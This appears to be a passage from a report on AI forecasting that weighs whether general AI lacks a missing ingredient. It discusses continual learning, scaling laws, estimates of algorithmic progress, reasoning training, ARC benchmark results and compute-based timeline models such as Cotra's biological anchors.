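### Learning that lasts

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that language models can't learn on the job as people do. A new employee is usually not much use for the first few months, and Patel says people become valuable by noticing their own mistakes and building up small improvements. He asks us to imagine teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After each attempt, the teacher writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next student, who has never held a saxophone. No student learns to play, however good the notes are. A language model is in much the same position because its parameters stay fixed after training, and it can carry only text from one task to the next.

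Neural networks have been known since at least 1989 to lose old skills as they learn new ones. That year, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to a number, and then to add two. As it learned to add two, it quickly lost the ability to add one.

We can see why in a network with two parameters. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both parameters start at 1. For the input (1, 1) it outputs 2, which we'll say is correct. Now we train it to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Only w₁ affects this output, so training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The new output is right, but the old input now gives 4. Setting w₁ to 3 and w₂ to −1 would fit both examples, but training on the new example alone doesn't change w₂. If we mix in the old example, training does reach those values.

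One known remedy is to keep practising the old material along with the new, but this is expensive for a large model, and nobody has made it work as smoothly as a person's memory. Researchers have also tried to limit the damage by changing fewer parameters. In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues reported giving a language model a large bank of memory slots and, when it learned new facts, updating only the slots used much more for those facts than for other text. Its score on a test of older knowledge dropped by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary retraining on the same new facts. This is a big improvement, but the method was used to teach the model facts, and Patel's saxophonist has to learn a skill.

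Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), raised a more basic objection in a conversation with Patel in September 2025. He said that language models learn what a person would say, while animals learn from what happens after they act. He argued that a system without a goal can't tell whether an action was good, so it can't learn from experience. He suggested that anyone who understood how a squirrel learns would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel wasn't persuaded that imitation is a dead end, because a model that has learned from text could then learn from rewards, and companies already train models in both ways.

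Benson-Tilsen doubts that continual learning would be enough even if it worked. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he complains that people often say "we just need X", then see a paper that achieves some version of X and assume they have all of it. Children's play, for example, is much richer than AlphaZero's games against itself. He expects that a language model that kept training forever would still be slow to form new concepts and rework old ones.

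Continual learning is still the candidate that best fits this report's definition of an ingredient, because making a model larger does not unfreeze its parameters. The best evidence against continual learning being a missing ingredient would be a system that improved as much over six months in an office as a new employee does, using only known parts such as notes, a long memory for recent text and regular retraining.

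### Scores for separate faculties

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure each gap separately. They scored AI models on ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total. A score of 100% would mean the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%.

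The scores for individual abilities are more useful than the totals. In mathematics, GPT-4 scored four out of ten and GPT-5 scored ten. In reasoning about unfamiliar problems, the score rose from zero to seven. These gaps had seemed fundamental to many people, but they narrowed in less than two and a half years. Both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that developers compensate for this weakness by letting models take in very long texts, which helps with a single task but doesn't let the model retain what it learned afterwards.

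GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean it is more than halfway there. Weighting the ten abilities equally is a choice, and a system with perfect marks in nine and none in memory would get 90% but still be unable to learn a job. Companies have also released much stronger models since GPT-5, so the marks for reasoning and vision are out of date. But the zero for memory comes from how the models work rather than how capable they are, so that mark will stay near zero until developers change how they work.

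In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) thinks the search for one missing ingredient is a mistake. Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. They include connecting symbols to the things they stand for and what an agent needs to take part in a legal system. He argues that nobody can translate the constraints at one level into those at another, so no single improvement can meet them all.

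The conclusion doesn't follow from the premise. Nobody can define a price in terms of physics, yet a farmer who grows more wheat also changes its price. A child also comes to meet all 23 constraints, if they are real, by growing up with one brain among other people. To his credit, Bakshi ends with five predictions and says which results on which types of benchmark would prove them wrong. If one new training method brought large gains on several constraints at once, his list would begin to look like a description of intelligence rather than a list of parts that engineers have to build.

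### Living things and algorithms

Unlike everyone discussed so far, the biologist Johannes Jaeger does not assume that some computer program could be generally intelligent. His *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) argues that general intelligence requires agency, and that only living things are agents in the proper sense.

A living cell makes itself. Its enzymes produce its membranes and proteins, which maintain the conditions the enzymes need to work. So the cell has a goal that nobody gave it, to go on existing. A program's goals come from outside, and someone can store, delete and reload it without any effort on its part. An organism also lives in what Jaeger calls a large world, where information is scarce and misleading and most problems are not clearly defined, whereas a program lives in a small world, where everything is already data in some format.

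He derives a problem about relevance from this. Before solving a problem, one has to decide which features of the situation matter. An algorithm that makes this decision by searching needs a well-defined set of possibilities to search, and choosing that set requires another decision about what matters, and so on forever.

Jaeger makes claims about both understanding and performance. He says that programs only mimic thought, however good the results. That might be true, but it doesn't affect a forecast of what machines will do. The same goes for John Searle's claim that a computer could hold a perfect conversation in Chinese without understanding a word. On performance, Jaeger accepts that algorithms can beat people at well-defined tasks, including long and intricate proofs. But he says they can't compete with people at tasks that require choosing goals, using common sense, coping with ambiguity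 or looking at a problem in a new way.

His own example suggests an answer to the argument about relevance. He says a bacterium can tell food from poison because evolution gave it mechanisms that do so. Evolution found those mechanisms by trying many and keeping the ones that worked, so it never had to solve the regress. Training a network works in much the same way. A company that tells an AI system to "make this business profitable" has supplied the goal from outside, but the system would still have to choose hundreds of smaller goals, and its effects on the world would be the same whether or not it wanted anything for itself. Language models also explain puns quite well, although he writes that a purely formal system has no double meanings.

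One could test the part of Jaeger's claim that matters for forecasts by giving people and machines vague problems, such as finding out why a school's pupils are unhappy, where they must first work out what the problem is. If the machines did as well as experienced people, Jaeger would be wrong about what algorithms can do, though he could still maintain that they understand nothing.

### Can a computer have mathematical insight?

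The physicist Roger Penrose has argued since 1989 that human mathematicians do something no computer can. He relies on a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any system of axioms and rules F that is rich enough for arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F proved G, then G would be false, and F would have proved a falsehood. So if F proves only truths, it can't prove G, and G is therefore true.

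Now suppose that F captures everything a mathematician can prove, because the mathematician's mind works like a computer program. Penrose says that the mathematician could see that F proves only truths and conclude that G is true. But then the mathematician knows something that F can't prove, which contradicts the assumption. Penrose concludes that the mind is not a program, and he suspects that it depends on undiscovered physics at work in tiny tubes inside neurons. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the quantum states this would require could last no more than about 10^−13 seconds, while neurons take thousandths of a second to fire. Penrose's supporters dispute the calculation.

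The usual reply, made by the philosopher Hilary Putnam and others, is that the mathematician may be unable to see that F proves only truths. A program that captured all of someone's mathematical ability would be too large for anyone to check by reading it. Mathematicians can also be wrong about much shorter systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a handful of axioms, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found that they contradicted one another. A mathematician who isn't certain about F knows only that *if* F proves only truths, then G is true, and a computer can prove that as well.

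Unlike Searle, Penrose makes a claim about performance, because he thinks that no computation could even simulate what a mathematician's brain does. A machine that did original work across all of mathematics, including proposing new axioms that mathematicians came to accept, would be strong evidence against him. Even if he were right about the brain, machines would not necessarily fall short in practice. All the mathematics that people will ever write down is finite, and for any finite text there is some program that prints it. Non-computable thought might still make such a program very hard to find.

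## Has AI advanced through scale or through new ideas?

If past AI systems had lacked an ingredient, more computing power should have stopped helping until somebody discovered it. We can check this against about seventy years of AI research.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, finds the same pattern in four fields. Researchers build knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a simpler method that uses far more computation overtakes the program. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech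 sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks that learned what to look for replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. Adding human knowledge to a system helps on today's computers, but soon after a typical research project ends, much more computation is available and the added knowledge gets in the way. He recommends search and learning, the two kinds of method that keep improving with more computation.

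This history counts against the many-heuristics view, at least as a plan for building AI by hand. But the winning methods were ideas too. Sutton writes that computing power helped once "a means was found to put it to good use". His lesson is a prediction about what kind of method will win. It doesn't imply that researchers already have that method, and he doubts that language models can learn from experience as animals do.

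He also picked cases in which the general method won. The General Problem Solver, a program from 1957 that was supposed to solve any well-defined problem by search, never got much beyond puzzles. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins far better than any earlier program in 2020, had a good deal of biology and geometry built into its design. (Its successor, AlphaFold 3, had less.)

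### The scaling hypothesis

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had much the same design as GPT-2 but 117 times as many parameters (175 billion). It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the writer Gwern Branwen took this as support for the hypothesis of that name, a strong form of the sufficiency-of-scale claim. It holds that intelligence is just simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience on a scale that was then out of reach.

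Branwen thought larger networks might develop new abilities because no network can memorise every sum on the internet, so with enough text, learning a general method of addition becomes a more efficient way to predict. Small transformers do make this kind of tradeoff, but language models use partial rules for arithmetic, which suggests that a single general method does not necessarily replace memorising.

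The blogger nostalgebraist expected much less. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* predicts that bigger models will make smaller prediction errors but will not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. They will get better at writing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but little will come of it. GPT-4 counts against this. OpenAI reported that it scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom tenth. However, much of the later improvement in reasoning came from a different kind of training, which neither writer forecast. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen judged that his hypothesis was holding up.

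### What a scaling law predicts

Both writers expected prediction error to keep falling, because it had been following a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with up to about 16 billion parameters and fitted this one:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

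L is the average log loss per token, using natural logarithms. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can be sure how a sentence will continue. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is from limited training data. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

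Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a company with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more text. DeepMind had trained a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. For Gopher the formula gives

1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99

Most of the avoidable loss comes from too little text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens needs roughly the same compute, and its predicted loss is

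1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

So a model a quarter of Gopher's size should predict text better. Hoffmann and colleagues built one, Chinchilla. It predicted text better than Gopher on every collection they tried and scored 67.5% on a broad exam, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. Later researchers found that different versions of the models' parameter counts differed by up to 15.2%, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the main conclusions still hold.

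The formula also shows that each improvement takes much more compute. If we multiply both Chinchilla's parameters and its data by ten, which takes a hundred times the compute, the loss falls from 1.94 to 1.81, removing half of the avoidable loss.

A lower loss doesn't guarantee any particular ability. Suppose that only one token in 100,000 depends on a certain kind of reasoning. A model that mastered it and cut the loss on those tokens by 5 would lower its average loss by 0.00005, too little to notice. The average can also fall a long way while that ability doesn't improve. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists emergent abilities, which appear in large models but not in small ones, and inverse scaling, where larger models do worse, among the phenomena that test the limits of simple scaling. Inverse scaling can happen when the most likely text is wrong. For example, in 2021 Stephanie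 Lin and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to repeat popular misconceptions.

The formula also applies only to text like the training text and to one family of methods. A model that reached a loss of 1.69 would predict such text as well as anything could, but we can't infer from the formula whether it could run a laboratory, or whether some other method could reach that loss with a thousandth of the data.

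### How much came from compute?

For some kinds of software, researchers can separate ideas from hardware by running new programs on old machines. Johannes Fichte and colleagues did this in 2020 with programs that solve logical formulas. Solvers from 2019 on computers from 1999 did about as well as solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019, so ideas and hardware contributed about equally. Andrej Karpathy tried something similar with a network that Yann LeCun's group built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. He kept the network the same size, updated the training methods and cut its errors by 60%.

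Nobody can train today's language models on the computers of 2012, so estimates of their algorithmic progress are statistical. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and adds a yearly improvement in efficiency to the scaling law. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of about 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, better algorithms had the same effect as 22,000 times more compute, while actual compute grew about a million times. Effective compute, the product of the two, grew about 22 billion times. That is about ten orders of magnitude, roughly six of which came from using more compute.

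They also estimated how much each cause reduced prediction error, and attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to greater scale and 5% to 40% to algorithms. Both methods attribute more of the progress to scale, but the exact figures are uncertain. Their data contain no direct example of a 22,000-fold saving, and newer algorithms usually arrived together with larger compute budgets, so the two effects are hard to separate.

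Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post that gives its author's own view, collects estimates that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of 1.1 to 300 each year. Its best guess is a factor of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This guess includes improvements in the training that follows pretraining (the initial training on text prediction), which Ho and colleagues left out. Compute budgets have grown about fourfold a year, so scale contributed more than ideas if algorithms and data save a factor of 2.8 each year, as Ho and colleagues' halving time implies, but less if they save a factor of 10. We therefore can't tell from this evidence which contributed more in recent years.

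Estimates of algorithmic progress can also mislead when they agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that give halving times of 6 to 8 months and argues that they measure three different things. One measures the cost of running a model, which has fallen mostly because companies train small models to imitate large ones.

### A few large steps or many small ones?

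Robin Hanson would expect many small improvements to account for most of the progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for them by taking a small modern transformer, reversing its improvements one at a time, and measuring how much extra compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern network would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main type of language network before transformers. The measured advantage was only 7.9 times, because the improvements' effects partly overlapped.

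This left a large gap between the measured savings and the 22,000-fold saving that Ho and colleagues had estimated. A likely explanation is that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. It rose from 7.9 times to 29 times when Gundlach and colleagues made both networks larger. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated a total saving of 3,360 times. The move from LSTMs to transformers and the better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues discovered together account for 88% of that saving on a logarithmic scale.

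If this is right, most of the progress in algorithms came from a few large steps, which became more valuable as compute grew. But the largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about a 100,000-fold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer was equivalent to only about a 7-fold increase in compute, with a range of 3 to 46.

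Among these advances, the transformer comes closest to being a necessary ingredient. Most improvements save a fixed fraction of the compute, so a richer company could do without them by buying more compute. But if the transformer's advantage over the LSTM keeps growing with scale, an LSTM would eventually need more compute than anyone could afford. It is unknown whether that would happen before or after general AI. Later recurrent networks such as Mamba have matched transformers of moderate size, so there may be several ways to get the same benefit.

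A large advance can also be a combination of smaller ones, as the transformer was. Researchers had been using attention in translation systems since 2014, and the transformer's other main parts were also known. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, showed that a network could work without recurrence.

Data may matter more than any of this. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han compared models and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Models after GPT-2 had better designs, but they also learned from much larger collections, which developers had filtered with classifiers trained to pick out useful text. Choosing better text, which is ordinary engineering, accounted for most of the gain in these small experiments, although Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on the models was unimportant.

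### Was reasoning training an ingredient?

OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe for such training. DeepSeek used the method Demski described, strengthening lines of reasoning that led to correct answers, as checked by a program. The first version of its model learned this way without worked examples of good reasoning. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics exam for American high school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it started to recheck its work.

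There is a good case for calling step-by-step reasoning a new ingredient. SemiAnalysis, a firm of industry analysts, claims in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of progress came from later training, without a larger base model. There is also a theoretical reason why size alone might not have been enough. A transformer does a fixed number of layers of computation for each token. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have shown that, under standard assumptions, a transformer that has to answer at once therefore can't solve some problems that need many steps in sequence, a limit that writing out intermediate steps removes.

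Language models could write out intermediate steps before there were reasoning models. In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues showed that including examples of step-by-step working in the prompt made large models much better at arithmetic. The idea of reinforcing successful actions is decades older. So every part of the method for training reasoning models was known, and the training mostly taught models to use an ability they already had. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that base models solved at least as many problems as their reasoning-trained versions when given hundreds of attempts at each. Researchers at Nvidia disputed this, saying that longer training led to solutions the base model never found. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as ten times more pretraining compute would have, which would be expensive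 but affordable.

Any invention can look like a combination of known parts afterwards, so a better test is whether ordinary engineering would have led to reasoning models. Other companies' results suggest that it would have. Alibaba, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI all had their own reasoning models within about four months of o1, though they had the advantage of knowing that it could be done.

Reasoning training applied known methods, so it does not meet the definition of a new ingredient. It still counts against the view that companies only had to make pretraining larger. Critics who said in 2020 that language models could not reason deliberately were largely right about the models of that time, though some wrongly added that deliberate reasoning would require an undiscovered principle.

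### The list of 2017

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman listed what they called core ingredients of human intelligence that the neural networks of the time lacked. They didn't claim that engineers would have to build these in, or that a network could never learn them, so they used "ingredient" more loosely than this report does. But the list is specific, it comes from leading cognitive scientists, and enough time has passed to check it.

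One item was learning to learn, which means using experience of earlier tasks to pick up a new one quickly. GPT-3 did this three years later because it was a larger model trained on more text. It remains unclear how far such models can learn things unlike anything in their training data.

Another was compositionality, the ability to combine known parts in new ways. Someone who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". In 2023 Lake himself closed some of this gap, working with Marco Baroni. They trained an ordinary transformer on a stream of small artificial languages, each with different meanings for its words, and it then interpreted new combinations about as well as people did. The improvement came from choosing better training tasks. The network still failed completely when it had to produce longer sequences than it had been trained on.

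AI models improved at intuitive physics by training on video. In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta reported tests of V-JEPA, an earlier version of the model that later controlled a robot arm. They showed it pairs of videos, one of which contained something impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. On one test, its prediction error was higher for the impossible video in 98% of pairs, though it did less well when objects collided. Language models that accept video scored close to chance on such tests, so training on more text had not closed this gap.

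Intuitive psychology is harder to judge. Michal Kosinski gave language models stories in which a character holds a false belief, for example because the label on a bag is wrong. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds. But Ullman, who co-wrote the 2017 list, had shown that small changes to such stories could make GPT-3.5 fail. When the bag was transparent and the character could see inside, GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed the label. Tests of cause and effect have a similar problem. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly identified which of two things causes the other in about 97% of cases in a well-known collection, but had memorised part of it.

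The last gap concerned speed of learning. Lake and colleagues chose Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo while jumping between ice floes. DeepMind's program had practised for 924 hours and scored less than a tenth of what a person did after two hours. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero beat the typical human score across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. It used an improved version of an existing method, which plans with a learned model of each game. It was still far below human level at Frostbite, and people still point to data efficiency as one of the gaps.

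Larger models closed one gap. Better tasks, different data or improved versions of known methods partly closed the others. None of these advances needed a principle unknown in 2017, unless the transformer, published that year, counts as one.

### Puzzles built to expose a gap

François Chollet designed his ARC puzzles so that knowledge and practice would help little. For several years scale hardly helped either. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored 5% in 2024. Then o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has since verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents a puzzle.

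Reasoning training, long computation on each puzzle, and some practice on similar puzzles closed the gap. Several years of larger pretraining had raised scores by only five percentage points, which is strong evidence that larger pretraining alone would not have been enough.

The foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. At least two people had solved each puzzle, but the reasoning models of the time scored in single digits, and models not trained to reason scored 0%. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6%. More reasoning helped again, and so did programs that made a model propose a solution, check it and try again. Practice may have helped too. The foundation noticed that an earlier version of Deep Think matched numbers to colours in the puzzles' usual way, even though the prompt never mentioned this code, so the model had probably seen a lot of ARC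 material in training.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning, and wasted moves lower the score. People can solve all of the games. The revised version of the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model at launch, 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July.

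On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes each state of the game to the model and carries out the moves it chooses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that the lower score came from the foundation's Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. The higher score came from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, which is the information in front of it at each step. A long game produces more information than a model can easily use, so it matters what the software keeps and how it presents it.

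The 62.7% score is the fair one for comparing Astra with other models, while the 99.9% score shows what Astra could do with better support. The scores suggest that the 37-point difference depended on managing information within a game, which known kinds of software could do. This is a narrower problem than continual learning, because the player only has to remember things until the game ends. Both scores come from the same day, so they don't measure progress over time. OpenAI announced that Astra saturates the test, while the foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is general AI.

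OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish full accounts of how they train their leading models, so nobody outside the companies can say for certain whether known methods or a new principle closed most of the gap between March and September.

### What closed gaps imply about open ones

Supporters of the no-missing-ingredient hypothesis point out that the list of things AI supposedly lacks keeps getting shorter. Critics answer that when a machine passes a test of some ability, this shows that the test was a poor measure of that ability.

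The critics are sometimes right, as the transparent bag and the colour code show. But Chollet and his colleagues designed each new set of puzzles to avoid the known weaknesses of the previous one. If models were only exploiting weaknesses, they should have taken longer to do well on the later sets. They took about five years on the first, less than a year on the second, and about six months on the third. Companies were also trying harder by then, so this comparison isn't conclusive. Still, a critic who rejects every test after a machine passes it has not named an ability that anyone could check.

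The supporters' argument is also weaker than it looks. Suppose experts named ten gaps a decade ago, and known methods have since closed nine. If known methods can close all ten, and each gap had a 90% chance of closing by now, the probability that exactly nine would have closed is 10 × 0.9^9 × 0.1, or about 39%. If instead one of the ten, we don't know which, needs an undiscovered ingredient, and the others each had the same 90% chance, the probability that all nine would have closed is 0.9^9, which is also about 39%. The record of nine closed gaps therefore favours neither side.

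The history of AI is good evidence against the idea that machines lack many separate principles. If five of the ten gaps had needed undiscovered ingredients, known methods could not have closed nine of them. The history is also evidence against claims that a particular gap needed a new ingredient, where known methods later closed it. This is a reason to distrust experts' sense of which gaps are fundamental, including their sense that the latest one is. But the history is weak evidence against a single missing ingredient, especially one that nobody has thought to put on a list.

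The remaining gaps are also harder than average, because the easy ones closed first. A gap deserves more attention if it has stayed open despite a great deal of compute and effort. Neural networks still lose old skills as they learn new ones. Researchers have known about this problem since 1989, and it has stayed open even though training compute has grown about a millionfold since 2014 alone. It is less clear how much effort companies have put into solving it, because until recently they could sell models that did not keep learning after deployment.

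## If nothing is missing, when should general AI be expected?

If no ingredient is missing, general AI will arrive once known methods have enough compute, data and refinement. Researchers can measure how fast these are growing, and the hypothesis would justify extrapolating from that growth. But predicting a date also requires an assumption about how much of each is enough.

Suppose effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, and general AI needs R times as much as the largest systems use now. Then

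years to wait = log R / log g

If effective compute grows tenfold each year, the wait is three years if R is a thousand and twelve years if R is a trillion. If it grows 3.6-fold each year, the waits are about five and 22 years. So two people who both think nothing is missing can disagree by nearly twenty years about when to expect general AI.

### Estimating the requirement from the brain

Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) uses the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI" with the methods of 2020, meaning a trained model whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra, who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, then estimated when somebody could afford that much compute. Her method became known as biological anchors. She warned that her figures were still in flux.

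Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) sets out the steps in Cotra's estimate. A brain performs the equivalent of very roughly 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. Growing up takes about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds, so a brain performs about 10^24 operations by adulthood. Cotra guessed that engineers' methods would be about a thousand times less efficient, which gives 10^27. She then raised the figure to 10^28, partly because companies could already nearly have afforded 10^27 operations and no such system existed.

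Cotra gave this estimate little weight, because the networks of the time needed far more data than a child gets. She gave most weight to estimates that assume a neural network with about the brain's processing power and use scaling laws to work out how many training examples it needs. The compute then depends on how much experience counts as one example, which she called the effective horizon length. A second's worth of text may be enough to tell whether a change has made a network better at predicting words, but it might take months to tell whether a change has made it better at running a company.

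| What training is assumed to require | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| As much computation as a brain does by the age of 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| A brain-sized network, with examples of up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| A brain-sized network, with examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| A brain-sized network, with examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
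| The brain's processing power, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| As much computation as all nervous systems did during evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all of these are too low.

To turn the requirement into a date, Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. The result was an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Holden Karnofsky explained the method in *Forecasting transformative AI* on his blog, Cold Takes, and stressed that nearly every version of it made transformative AI likely this century.

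### Which inputs were wrong

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), using John Crox's comparison of the predicted growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra was close on spending and the price of compute. Her main mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when Epoch's figure is 200%. She also made a smaller error by not accounting for training runs getting longer. Overall, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold.

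Cotra based her figure for algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, and wrote that she spent less time on this input than on any other. The study found that the compute needed to match a network from 2012 halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because nobody could yet optimise for it directly. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements.

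The expected date depends heavily on the growth rate, as a rough calculation shows. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, and the middle estimate in the table is 3 × 10^34, so the gap in 2020 was a factor of 10^11. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it closes that gap in about 20 years, by 2040. (Cotra's date is later because she expected growth to slow after 2025 and gave some weight to larger requirements.) If it grows 10.7-fold a year, it closes the gap in about 11 years, by 2031. Crox did the calculation more carefully, using a 2023 version of the model by Tom Davidson that also lets AI speed up AI research, and got 2030.

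At the faster rate, the choice of anchor has surprisingly little effect on the predicted date. Moving from the middle estimate to the one for the longest examples multiplies the requirement by more than 300 but delays the date by only two and a half years. Alexander notes that using only the most plausible anchor barely changes the forecast.

But the retrospective can be used to check only the growth rates, because nobody has built transformative AI, so nobody knows what it requires. Alexander judges Cotra's date too late by comparing it with what forecasters believe now. He finds 2030 credible partly because it matches the current mood, so if that mood is wrong, his correction may be wrong too. Epoch's figure that efficiency triples each year is also only an estimate, and other estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely.

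The model also had enough adjustable parts to produce other dates. In a comment on the retrospective, one reader of Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had influenced the result, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else if the figure for algorithmic progress had made the date sound absurd. As evidence, the reader pointed out that when Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022, she listed around five changes that brought the date forward, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander doubts that social pressure influenced the result, because Cotra used the only suitable study available. The 2022 changes show that a careful forecaster could have got an earlier date from the same framework, though they don't show bias. Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety, made the more useful criticism that Cotra used single values for very uncertain rates,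 so the model gave too little probability to early dates.

### Ranking brains and machines by compute

In 2022 Cannell proposed a much simpler model, in which the ability of a well-designed learner depends mainly on its total training compute:

P = C × T

Here C is the number of operations in each step of learning and T is the number of steps. For a brain, C is roughly the number of connections between neurons. A honeybee has about 10^9 connections, each working at up to 100 steps a second, and matures in about 10^6 seconds, so its P is 10^17. Cannell used the same method to estimate P at 2 × 10^22 for a raven and 10^25 for a human. GPT-3's P was between these two, at 3 × 10^23.

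He predicted that AI would match human intelligence between 2026 and 2032, and gave general AI a 75% chance of arriving by 2032. His requirement is a thousand times lower than the lowest in Cotra's table, because he assumed that artificial networks learn about as efficiently as brains. He thought new algorithms might well be necessary, but because "ideas are cheap, hardware is not", he didn't expect them to cause much delay.

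Later models have passed his threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 in 2022 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and that some models released in 2025 took over ten times as many. GPT-4 knew more than any person does, but it scored only 27% on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure of general intelligence. But Cannell considered his figure for the brain uncertain by about a factor of ten, and expected success to become likely only when many projects had well over that figure. So GPT-4 does not refute his forecast, which still has six years to run.

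Newer models are more of a problem for the formula. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a sixth of GPT-4's total, yet DeepSeek-V3 did better on most tests. Cannell could replace compute with effective compute, but to place the human brain on that scale, he would need to know how efficient the brain's learning method is. Those who believe in an undiscovered core think the brain's method is far more efficient than any in use.

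### Extrapolating what models can do

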